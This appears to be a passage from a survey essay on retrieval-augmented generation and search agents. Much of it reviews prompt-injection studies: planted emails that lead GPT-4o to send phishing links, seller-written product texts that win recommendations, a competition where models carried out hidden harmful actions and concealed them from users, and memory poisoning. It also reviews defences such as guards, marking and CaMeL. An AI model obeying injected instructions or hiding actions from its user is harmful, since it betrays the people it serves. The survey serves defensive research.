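The size of the collection had no visible effect on whether attacks succeeded. To enter the top five, a planted text has to outscore the document that would otherwise be fifth, so Chang and colleagues measured that document's similarity to the question. It averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where every attack succeeded. On MS MARCO it averaged about 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. As with planted false claims, an attack is less likely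 to succeed when the store already holds several passages that closely match the question.

The attacker also needs to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. A text tuned on a small Qwen embedding model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used an OpenAI one. Rewording the question gave little protection, lowering the retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections.

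Chang and colleagues then gave the top five documents to 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The planted text told the model to give the same answer to every question. Most models gave that answer in nearly every case where they would otherwise have answered differently, and instruction-tuned models were generally more vulnerable than base models. Chang and colleagues conclude that nearly any language model can be hijacked once such a text is among the top $k$ documents.

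Their own tests of GPT-4o don't support such a broad claim. They planted one email in a real user's mailbox and had an agent answer ten questions about it, five times each. The search returned the planted email almost every time. But a similar instruction to give a fixed answer worked on GPT-4o in only 2% to 16% of runs, depending on how they had made the email retrievable, and on GPT-4o mini in 0% to 4%. An instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts worked on GPT-4o in 92% to 99% of runs. Putting an instruction in the context is therefore not enough to make the model follow it, and how often the model does so depends heavily on what the instruction is.

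An attack's success also depends on the system around the model. An instruction to run a harmful program succeeded in 2% to 4% of runs with a single GPT-4o agent, but in 56% to 80% when several GPT-4o agents divided the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program had received it from another agent and never saw the email it came from.

Each test also had a frozen-context version, with the bare instruction already in the context. The attack sometimes succeeded more often in the frozen test than in the end-to-end test, and sometimes less often. GPT-4o sent the phishing emails in every frozen run, slightly more often than end to end. GPT-4o mini ran the harmful program in 4% of frozen runs but in 18% to 26% of end-to-end runs. The end-to-end texts contained extra words that matched the question, which may have made the instruction look more relevant to the task.

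### The same attacks with a reranker

Chang and colleagues didn't test hybrid search or a reranker. Yin and colleagues included a reranker when they retested seven published attacks in May 2026, using product search, where sellers have an obvious motive to get their products recommended. One model, Qwen3-8B, reranked the ten retrieved products, kept five, and recommended three of those. For 200 searches with BM25 and 200 with dense retrieval, they altered the description of the product that the reranker had originally placed tenth. An attack succeeded if that product's title appeared in the recommendations.

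The simplest attack appends the same command to every description. With BM25, the retriever still returned 101 of the 200 altered products (50.5%). The reranker passed on 31 of those (15.5% of the 200), and the answering model recommended 24 (12.0%). In the three-factor formula,

$$P(\text{change})=0.505\times0.307\times0.774\approx0.12$$

About 31% of the retrieved texts reached the context, and 77% of those succeeded. In the frozen test, which skipped the retriever but kept the reranker, the answering model recommended 82 of the 200 products (41%).

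The appended command probably made the descriptions less similar to the search query, just as unrelated sentences lowered the scores of relevant sentences in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests. But retrieval losses explain only part of the fall from 41.0% to 12.0%. The reranker kept 65% of the altered products in the frozen test and only 31% of those the retriever returned in the end-to-end test.

The order of the reranker's input may account for some of this difference. Yin and colleagues moved altered products between sixth and tenth place in that input and left the other eight products where they were. The reranker put products with the fixed command in its top three 66.2% of the time when they started in tenth place and 31.2% when they started in sixth. The frozen test always put them tenth, the place from which they most often reached the top three, while in the end-to-end test their place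 depended on the retriever.

The answering model showed the opposite pattern. When it received the ten products directly, it recommended altered products less often when they were in tenth place than in sixth, for all seven attacks. So an attacker can't choose one position that works best on both models.

Two of the seven attacks don't rely on commands. In these, a language model writes a product review or buying advice that repeats the words of the search, working from examples that contain praise but no commands to the reader. Another attack refines commands by trial and error against the answering model. The remaining three append strings of tokens optimised with access to the model's parameters. The table gives success rates averaged over both retrievers, and its last row averages the three optimised attacks. For the first column of figures, the answering model received all ten products,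 with the altered one last, and no reranker was used.

| Text added to the product | Answering model alone | Reranker, no retriever | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Buying advice | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Refined command | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Optimised strings | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

With dense retrieval, the buying-advice attack succeeded 59.0% of the time in the whole pipeline, compared with 54.5% in the frozen test with a reranker. The retriever returned 98.5% of the attack texts, the reranker passed on 74% of those, and the answering model recommended the product for 81% of the texts it received. Repeating the search terms probably helped, since Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers rank texts higher for literal matches and repetition. For products that started in sixth place, the average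 success rate of all seven attacks with dense retrieval was also higher in the whole pipeline (34.1%) than in the frozen test (31.4%).

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overstated the danger. Their best support is the comparison between the last two columns of the table, but they also say the earlier studies used no reranker, which makes the first column closer to what those studies measured. Compared with that column, the fixed command, the review and the buying advice all did better in the whole pipeline, and only the refined command did much worse. The optimised strings hardly worked even when the answering model received them directly, so retrieval can't be the main reason they failed.

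The reranker explains much of this pattern. It is a language model that reads the same altered text, so the text can influence it too. It raised the fixed command's success rate from 11.0% to 43.5%, but the retriever then removed most of that gain. A reranker that assigns scores without following instructions might behave differently.

Yin and colleagues tested only one domain and one 8-billion-parameter model, which they chose partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. Their pipeline used only product titles and descriptions. A real shop could also use ratings and sales, which are harder for a seller to fake.

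Yin and colleagues' fixed command was retrieved about half the time with BM25, while Chang and colleagues' bare instruction was never retrieved. This is probably because Yin and colleagues attached the command to a description that already ranked well, whereas Chang and colleagues planted a new document with nothing relevant in it. An attacker who can edit a page that people already find therefore has an easier task than one who adds a page. Neither study tests whether text tuned to a retriever, like Chang and colleagues', would also get past a reranker.

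### How often leading models obey

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most from 2025. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the participant write one piece of the content the agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user.

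The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models obeyed the injected instructions more often than this, because an attempt counted as a success only if the final reply also hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid the attack in about half of those. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

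This was a frozen-context test, because the attacker's text always reached the model. Participants could also see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the rates are per attempt, so they include failed drafts and beginners' mistakes, and an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it.

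The average also hides how unevenly the successes were spread. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or some 324 per scenario if they divided them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

$$1-0.995^{324}\approx 80\%$$

and participants should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13. So the model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, and 0.5% is a poor guide to the risk in any particular one.

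Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 of these attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a stronger model look almost immune.

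*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in synthetic documents that models used to produce compliance paperwork. The average success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 84% to 90% against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The kind of instruction mattered here as well. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions worked 30% of the time, but attempts to make it falsify information worked every time. A false entry in a technical document looks like ordinary data, so a model trained to distrust commands may still accept it.

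*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Part of this improvement may be specific to those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues had given each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones to help make its models more robust, and nobody had tuned the old attacks to the new models.

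Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore had a group of AI agents search for new attacks. The agents tried candidate texts, saw how the target model responded, and shared notes and their best results. In each of the 100 test scenarios, the attack had to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, a tutoring service's reply to a booking request had to make the model record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

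The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust models, including models that had done well on the competition's attacks. All the target models resisted less as the attacking model became more capable. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, showed very little resistance despite their high scores on ordinary benchmarks.

These results can't be compared directly with the competition's percentages, because Kurakin and colleagues count the share of scenarios in which a long search finds a successful attack, while the competition counted the share of attempts that succeeded. The actions Kurakin and colleagues try to trigger are also mostly harmless, and a model that makes a pointless entry in a health tracker might still refuse to send a stranger someone's passwords. They chose such actions to separate a model's ability to ignore unauthorised instructions from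 its ability to recognise harm, and they point out that an attacker might combine harmless steps into something harmful. They also switched off the protections that Google adds outside the Gemini models, so a complete Google product may be harder to attack.

### Training and marking

Developers can train a model to give the system's and user's instructions priority over anything in a document. The low rates for the Claude and GPT models suggest that training can help a great deal, since Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on the model family and its training than on general capability. But such training doesn't guarantee robustness. The open models in the competition were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, and they included SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injections.

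The strongest objection is that stopping known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed attack texts had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. That autumn, Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt their texts to each defence and got past twelve published defences, raising attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Developers can train models on the new attacks, but attackers can then search for others.

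Training also can't settle which instructions the user wants followed. A model that ignores all instructions in documents will be less useful to someone who asks it to follow a manual, while one that follows any plausible instruction will be easier to exploit.

A developer can also mark untrusted text, for example by putting tags around each retrieved passage and telling the model that the contents are data. David C cites a Microsoft study in which marking made injections less likely to succeed, and the method adds almost no overhead. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the passage, so an attacker can write something that looks like the end of the marked section or a message from the user. When Dziemian and colleagues transferred attacks to other models, fake formatting and messages of this kind were among the most successful strategies, working about 30% of the time. A program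 can strip exact copies of the real marks from a passage, but the model may still respond to imitations.

### Detectors

A detector, or guard, is a separate program that looks for injected instructions before the answering model reads them. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. For one of the four models tested, the paper's new attack succeeded 55.4% of the time without a defence and 12.4% with a detector. With only a warning added to the prompt, it succeeded 56.9% of the time, although the warning reduced an older attack's success rate from 37.6% to 14.4%.

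In Yin and colleagues' tests, none of the three ready-made guards recognised more than a few of the seven attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard had an F1 score of 95.6% on the fixed command but 0.5% or less on the review, the buying advice and the refined command, the three attacks that worked best in the whole pipeline. The low scores on the first two make sense, since a guard that looks for commands has little to detect in a favourable review.

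Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on altered and unaltered products from 104 searches. Its average F1 rose to 96.9% when half the documents were altered, but was only 81.2% when about one in ten was. The reason is largely arithmetic. If a guard flags a share $t$ of altered documents and a share $f$ of clean ones, and a share $a$ of all documents are altered, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

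$$\frac{t\,a}{t\,a+f\,(1-a)}$$

The results for the even mixture imply that $t$ was about 97% and $f$ about 2.8%. At those rates, 79% of the alarms should be correct when one document in ten is altered. The measured figure was about 71%, so the guard probably flagged a slightly larger share of the clean documents than it did in the even mixture, unless there were more than nine clean documents for each altered one.

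In most document stores, altered texts would be much rarer. If one in 1,000 were altered, with the same $t$ and $f$, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct, and the guard would remove 2.8% of all clean documents. Losing those documents might be acceptable in a shop with many similar products, but if a company's document store has only one passage on a procedure and the guard removes it by mistake, the model can't answer from it.

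The tuned guard's training data also included all seven attacks, applied to other products. The test therefore doesn't show whether the guard would detect a new attack, or versions of these seven revised to evade it. David C similarly warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

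Some developers accept that the model may follow an injected instruction, and limit what it could then do. An early design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One language model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the program needs, such as a date or a name, so the text can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

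If the Aldmoor system worked this way and its program accepted only a year from the model that reads the passages, the hotel advertisement could not appear in the answer, even if that model followed the hidden sentence. A passage that gave a false year would still change the answer, because the program would accept that year.

The strongest objection is that many useful tasks don't fit a program written in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the new emails request, the assistant can't plan its actions until it has read the emails. The user would have to approve the actions one by one, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. The design also gives less protection to systems that only answer questions. If the user wants a summary in free text, the second model has to write it, and an injected instruction can still affect the summary.

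A simpler rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. Under this rule, the agent in Chang and colleagues' experiment couldn't have emailed the user's contacts after reading the planted message. It also couldn't have emailed them at the user's request, unless the user started a new task without the stranger's email in the context.

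David C argues that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and that developers should reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. His argument rests on how current models process text, so it doesn't rule out a future model that handles instructions and data separately. Such a model would still have to decide which instructions in a document the user wants followed. For now, he advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. He also advises them to log tool calls, because an attacker will probably fail several times before finding a text that works. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

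## Experiments with agents: searches, tools and memories that the model fetches for itself

An agent writes its own queries, so each passage it reads can change what it searches for next. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of agentic RAG, describe this as a loop. At step $t$ the agent has a working memory $M_t$, which starts with the user's question. The model chooses its next action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid M_t)$. It can search, reason, use a tool or stop. The result $o_t$ of a search then joins the memory:

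$$M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{o_t\}$$

When the model stops searching, it answers from what is in the memory. A wrong passage can affect only the answer in a pipeline that searches once, but in this loop it can also affect the next query, and so every later passage.

### How a wrong first passage redirects a search

In an invented example, a user asks an agent what year the Aldmoor bridge designer's next bridge opened. The agent has to find the designer, then the designer's next bridge, then the year it opened.

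1. The agent searches for "Aldmoor bridge engineer". The top passage describes the repairs of 1958 and names the engineer in charge, Thomas Vale. The passage that names the designer, Edith Harrow, calls the bridge "the crossing" and misses the top-k cut.
2. The agent searches for "next bridge by Thomas Vale", and the retriever returns a passage about Vale's bridge at Kesterby.
3. The agent searches for "Kesterby bridge opening year", finds 1964 and gives that as the answer.

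The last two searches each returned results that matched the query. A better retriever would not have helped at those steps, because neither query mentioned Harrow. The agent could have recovered after the first search by noticing that the engineer for the 1958 repairs probably hadn't designed a bridge that opened in 1931, and then searching again for the designer.

Suppose each search finds the right passage with probability $p$, and the agent notices a miss with probability $n$ and tries once more with an equally good query. It then completes all three steps with probability

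$$\bigl(p+(1-p)\,n\,p\bigr)^3$$

With $p=0.7$, this is 34% if the agent never notices a miss, 52% if it notices half and 75% if it notices all. The true chance of recovery may be lower, because the wrong passage is still in the context when the agent writes its second query.

Such leftovers take up much of an agent's context. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the final context of an agent that used BM25 to work on 100 questions. Text from documents outside the labelled evidence made up 74.4% of that context, though some of it may have supplied useful clues. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested shortening long results and deleting older ones once they exceeded 240,000 characters. The agent answered 77 of 100 questions correctly with these measures and 72 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Deleting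 a passage does not remove the queries and conclusions that the agent wrote after reading it.

### Different retrievers with the same agent

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test with a fixed store of 100,195 web documents and 830 questions to separate the retriever's contribution from the agent's. Each question combines several clues. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 on cultural traditions, science and cooking, with three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal. The answer is a paper on bread making. On average, 6.1 documents per question hold evidence, and 2.9 of them contain the answer. The agent's search tool returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

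The table gives the results from the later version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each cell shows accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The embedding model is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Agent's model | No search | BM25 | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% (23.2) | 70.1% (21.7) |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% (25.9) | 63.5% (24.0) |
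| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% (19.5) | 42.9% (18.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% (10.0) | 36.8% (9.0) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% (11.2) | 36.1% (10.2) |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% (10.4) | 35.4% (8.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% (10.6) | 33.0% (9.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% (7.4) | 28.7% (6.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% (0.9) | 10.4% (0.9) |
| Search-R1 32B | 0.5% | 3.9% (1.8) | 10.4% (1.7) |

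The embedding model raised accuracy for all ten agents, by 6 to 22 points. With it, the first eight agents also made 0.8 to 2.0 fewer searches per question, a slightly smaller reduction than the one to three that the paper mentions. Chen and colleagues tried three more retrievers with the last two agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1. Qwen3-32B scored 4.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, 7.8% with a 4-billion-parameter one and 9.2% with ReasonIR. Search-R1 scored 5.7%, 9.4% and 9.4% with the same three retrievers. The number of searches barely changed.

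An agent can make up for many of a weak retriever's misses by searching repeatedly. Given the whole question as its query, BM25 finds only 4.7% of the evidence documents in its first 100 results, while the embedding model finds 47.7%. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries, it received at most about 116 BM25 results per question, but these included 61.7% of the evidence. With the embedding model, it found 79.0%. The embedding model's advantage therefore shrank from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.3, but GPT-5's accuracy was still 14 points lower with BM25.

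GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search and 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the labelled evidence. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. Most of the failures therefore occur before the model has the evidence, although the comparison also removed the distractors and gave the models whole documents instead of the first 512 tokens. GPT-5 and o3 answered a fifth to a quarter of the questions without any search, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the original BrowseComp questions were in these models' training data.

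The choice of retriever still matters for a newer model. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano on all 830 questions and got 30.5% with BM25 and 48.2% with dense retrieval. Higher scores on the benchmark in 2026 come mostly from agents that search differently. Li and colleagues reached 80.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ordinary file-search commands. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports 84% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a new search method that needs about half as many tool calls as its most accurate rival. That result covers only 100 questions, so its standard error is nearly 4 points.

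Small differences between papers are also hard to interpret because the BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard accepts grades from two judge models. This may be why GPT-5 with the same embedding model scores 70.1% in one paper and 71.7% in another.

### Keyword and file search

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agent searched the files directly from a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, instead of using a retriever. Its main command was grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. An agent can search for "Aldmoor", keep only the lines that also contain "engineer", and then read the text around them. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 80.0% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 69.0% when it used the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Running the full set cost $1,016 instead of $1,440.

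On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the embedding model and 61% with only grep and a command for reading files. Grep and BM25 both match words, so grep's higher score doesn't show that matching words works better than embeddings. BM25 and the embedding model returned a short list of documents, while grep could find a line anywhere in any document. In the standard BrowseComp-Plus setup, the agent sees only the opening of each result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, so part of grep's advantage probably comes from access to the full text. The agent that scored 80.0% was also built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which may have helped.

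The agent with the full terminal scored higher even though it surfaced only 28.0% of the answer documents in the 100-question test, compared with 56.7% for the embedding model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions with the terminal that it missed with the embedding model. The retriever had returned all of the answer documents for 59 of these questions, some for 83 and none for 34. Li and colleagues describe the 83 as broken chains of evidence. But if "gold" has its usual meaning in this benchmark, a document containing the answer had already come up in each of the 83, and the agent either didn't see the relevant part or didn't recognise it.

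Terminal search gets worse quickly as the store grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the store to 200,000 documents, tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the model reached the limit on tool calls in 20 of the 100 questions. A common word matches too many lines in a large store, and the search command doesn't rank them.

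Kim and colleagues' IndexAct lets an agent search with exact conditions, as it would in a terminal, but runs them on an index. The agent might ask for all documents containing "Aldmoor" and get a count of 212, then require "engineer" nearby and get a count of 9 (invented numbers). The agent reads text only when it requests it, and it can reuse or combine earlier sets of documents. Accuracy on 100 questions stayed between 70% and 74% as the store grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents.

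Every method in the comparison used GPT-5.4 nano as the agent's model. The last four columns show results on question sets answered from about 20 million Wikipedia passages.

| Search method | BrowseComp-Plus | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 37.8% | 68.4% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Dense retrieval | 48.2% | 44.4% | 69.2% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Terminal | 63.0% | 42.0% | 68.6% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
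| IndexAct | 73.5% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 69.2% | 71.2% |

Dense retrieval scored well below the terminal on BrowseComp-Plus but above it on all four Wikipedia sets. Li and colleagues had reported a 30.7-point lead for the terminal on a group of question sets that included these four. But their terminal agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the best agent with a retriever used a 14-billion-parameter model, so that lead is weak evidence about the search methods themselves. IndexAct is the researchers' own system, and it leads dense retrieval on the Wikipedia sets by at most 2.6 points.

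The benefit of file search varies in other document collections. For questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that ordinary embedding search scored 27% lower than file search. Contextual embeddings, in which each passage carries a note on its place in the document, came within 12% of file search. Adding file search to them raised their score by 15%, which would put it about level with file search alone.

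*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested how well the same 122-billion-parameter Qwen model found code with an unrestricted shell, BM25, dense retrieval, or a router that chose between the two retrievers. All four setups scored within about 4 points of one another, and the ranking of the three search tools changed between samples of 30 and 96 questions. The paper attributes the limit on scores to which candidate file the model chooses, rather than to how it finds the candidates. With so few questions, the test could have missed a real difference of several points.

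### Navigation without a retriever at query time

In *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (October 2026), Wan, Jünger and colleagues built DecisionRAG, which searches as a person in a library might, choosing a subject, then a book, then a page. At each level, a language model receives the question and the available branches and outputs the probability that each branch is worth exploring, without writing any text. For Natural Questions, the system searched 2.68 million Wikipedia paragraphs. It chose 150 of 1,000 groups of pages, then 30 pages, and then ranked the paragraphs on those pages.

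| Method | Right paragraph first | Recall@10 | Exact match of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 46.2% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Dense retrieval, then Qwen3 reranker | 48.0% | 89.0% | 52.4% |
| DecisionRAG | 65.4% | 86.7% | 54.2% |
| DecisionRAG with dense results added | 66.4% | 88.9% | 54.8% |

DecisionRAG ranked a right paragraph first far more often than dense retrieval did, but its recall@10 was about the same. The answering model received five paragraphs, so it usually had a right one with either method, which probably explains why answer accuracy differed by only a point or two. The benefit was larger on a set of conversations about technical documentation, where judges accepted 44.1% of the answers with DecisionRAG, 39.4% with dense retrieval and a reranker, and 31.4% with dense retrieval alone.

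Wikipedia has no hierarchy above the page, so Wan, Jünger and colleagues built one by grouping page embeddings. The method therefore still relies on embeddings to organise the store, though it doesn't use a retriever when a question arrives. It also can't return to a branch it has discarded. When the system kept only 1% of the groups, recall@10 fell to 63.7%, because the right page was often in a discarded group. An agent can recover from such a mistake by writing a new query, and DecisionRAG can recover if the dense results are added.

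These experiments suggest that file search works best when a question contains exact names or phrases, the documents are long and the store is small enough to scan. Dense retrieval works better for short passages in a very large store, particularly if the question and passage use different words. Navigation is most useful when the store has clear topics and the system can pass only one or two passages to the model. If an agent can use several tools, combining file search with embeddings protects against the weaknesses of each.

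### Fetching tools

A tool is a function an agent can call, for example to send an email or change a booking. When the tool descriptions don't all fit in the context, a retriever fetches the ones that best match the task, and the agent can use only those tools. A model may still know a fact from training if it doesn't receive the relevant passage, but it usually can't carry out an action without the tool's description.

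Suppose a user asks an assistant to call off Thursday's meeting. The right tool is described as "delete calendar event", which shares no words with the request. A retriever that favours literal matches might return "start a video call" instead. The agent may then report that it can't help, search again for a calendar tool, or use a poor substitute such as emailing the participants. The email could do more harm than a wrong answer, since people may act on it while the meeting stays in the calendar.

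A task that needs several tools can fail if the retriever misses any one of them. If the retriever has an independent 90% chance of finding each of three tools, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of missing tools in a controlled experiment, though they removed the tools themselves and no retriever was involved. With the full set of terminal commands, GPT-5.4 nano answered 73% of the 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. With only grep and file reading, it answered 61%, at about a third of the cost. In a similar test by Kim and colleagues, an agent that could no longer combine sets of documents tried to compensate by making more model calls, 54.9 per question instead of 42.9, but its accuracy still fell from 74% to 62%.

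### Fetching memories

Some agents keep records of earlier conversations or tasks and search them when a new task arrives. According to Mishra and colleagues, such a memory often works like RAG over the agent's own history and stores past experiences as embeddings. One early system, Reflexion, saved written reflections on failed attempts and used them in the next attempt.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about past conversations, using four agent programs. When the results went straight into the context, grep led to more correct answers with every combination of program and model. Past conversations contain many names, dates and exact phrases, which suit grep. The questions tested recall of facts, not whether an agent imitates the right past action.

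An agent that imitates its own records can keep repeating an error. Suppose it has records of five similar refund requests, four handled correctly and one incorrectly. For each new request, it imitates one record at random and saves the result as another record. This process is a Pólya urn. The expected share of wrong records stays at 20% however many requests arrive, so on average the agent doesn't improve with experience. The share in any one agent's memory varies by chance, and has a 1 in 16 probability of eventually settling above one half. If someone checks each result and saves only the correct ones, the share of wrong records shrinks towards zero.

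Similarity search can make this worse than random choice would. If the wrong record uses the same words as most new requests, the retriever may rank it first every time.

Mishra and colleagues list memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a harmful record into the store, among the main risks of agentic RAG. The attacker needs to get the record stored only once, a step that *Hidden in Memory* treats separately, but later tasks give it many chances to be retrieved and used. If the agent stores it with probability $s$, and each of $m$ later tasks retrieves and uses it with probability $u$, the chance that it affects at least one of them is

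$$s\,\bigl(1-(1-u)^m\bigr)$$

If we assume $s=0.5$ and $u=0.3$, the chance is 15% for one task but 49% for ten. Halving $u$ would lower the ten-task figure only to 40%, while halving $s$ would lower it to 24%. For an agent with a long-lived memory, better checks on what enters the store therefore protect more than an equal improvement in how the model treats what it retrieves. The calculation assumes the tasks are independent and nobody deletes the record.

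### When agents stop searching

An agent that stops searching too early leaves evidence unread. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B at three levels of reasoning effort with the same embedding model. At low effort it made 1.9 searches per question and answered 13.4% correctly. At medium effort it made 13.6 searches and scored 29.9%, and at high effort it made 23.9 searches and scored 34.6%. Accuracy rose 16.5 points with the first 12 or so extra searches, but only 4.7 points with the next 10 or so. More effort also changes how the model reasons, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra searches alone. The larger gpt-oss-120B scored 37.6% at medium effort with 9.6 searches per question.

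Agents may sometimes stop searching early because they are confident in their answers. Chen and colleagues asked each agent how sure it was of its answer and calculated calibration error, the typical distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the embedding model, this error was 9% for GPT-5, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 answered 35% of the questions correctly, so most of its calibration error must come from overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after six searches on average, having found 35% of the evidence.

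Search results can also affect when an agent stops searching. When Kim and colleagues added short text previews to IndexAct's results, the agent made fewer calls and read 52.5% of the evidence instead of 63.9%. They suggest that the agent found a plausible clue in a preview and answered before checking the other conditions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70%, but that is a difference of only four questions out of 100, so the drop in evidence read is the more reliable result.

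### Whether agents check sources

Agents with access to full documents may open few of them. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 got about 50 results from ten searches per question and opened fewer than two documents. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions. Opening a document is only a rough sign of checking, since an agent may read it to find the answer rather than to test a claim.

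Citations have the same limitation, because an agent can choose the right one without having compared the source with any other. With the embedding model, 83.4% of the documents GPT-5 cited were labelled as evidence, compared with 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.0% for Qwen3-32B. These agents only had to answer questions, so the figures don't show whether an agent would check who wrote a page before sending money or changing a file based on that page.

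### Result rank and choice

A high rank can affect an agent's choice by getting an item into the context. Kim and colleagues point out that some file-search tools show matches in the order a retriever ranks the documents and stop after a fixed amount of text. Matches in highly ranked documents can fill that space, so the agent never sees a useful line further down.

Rank can also affect which item the agent chooses from those it sees, though a higher position doesn't always help. In Yin and colleagues' product-search tests, the reranker and the answering model favoured altered products in opposite positions.

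Those tests measured recommendations of products whose text was written to win recommendations, not ordinary purchases. In a normal result list, higher-ranked products may also match the request better, so a preference for them could be sensible. To measure the effect of rank alone, an experimenter would show an agent the same unaltered products in random order and count its purchases at each position.

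### What fixed stores and short answers leave out

The web changes daily, so BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed store to make experiments repeatable. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding web pages until the store held 9.77 million documents. (The paper gives this as roughly a tenfold increase, but by its own counts the larger store has about 98 times as many documents.) Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding model but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The test covered only Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, which both search very little, so it can't show how an agent that makes 20 searches would perform with the larger store.

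The store is also unusually helpful because Chen and colleagues kept only the 830 of 1,266 questions for which o3 and human annotators could assemble enough evidence. Every question therefore has an answer in the store, and an agent never earns credit for concluding that the evidence doesn't exist. The documents are plain text, without the interactive pages, images and unprocessed PDFs that an agent would find on the web.

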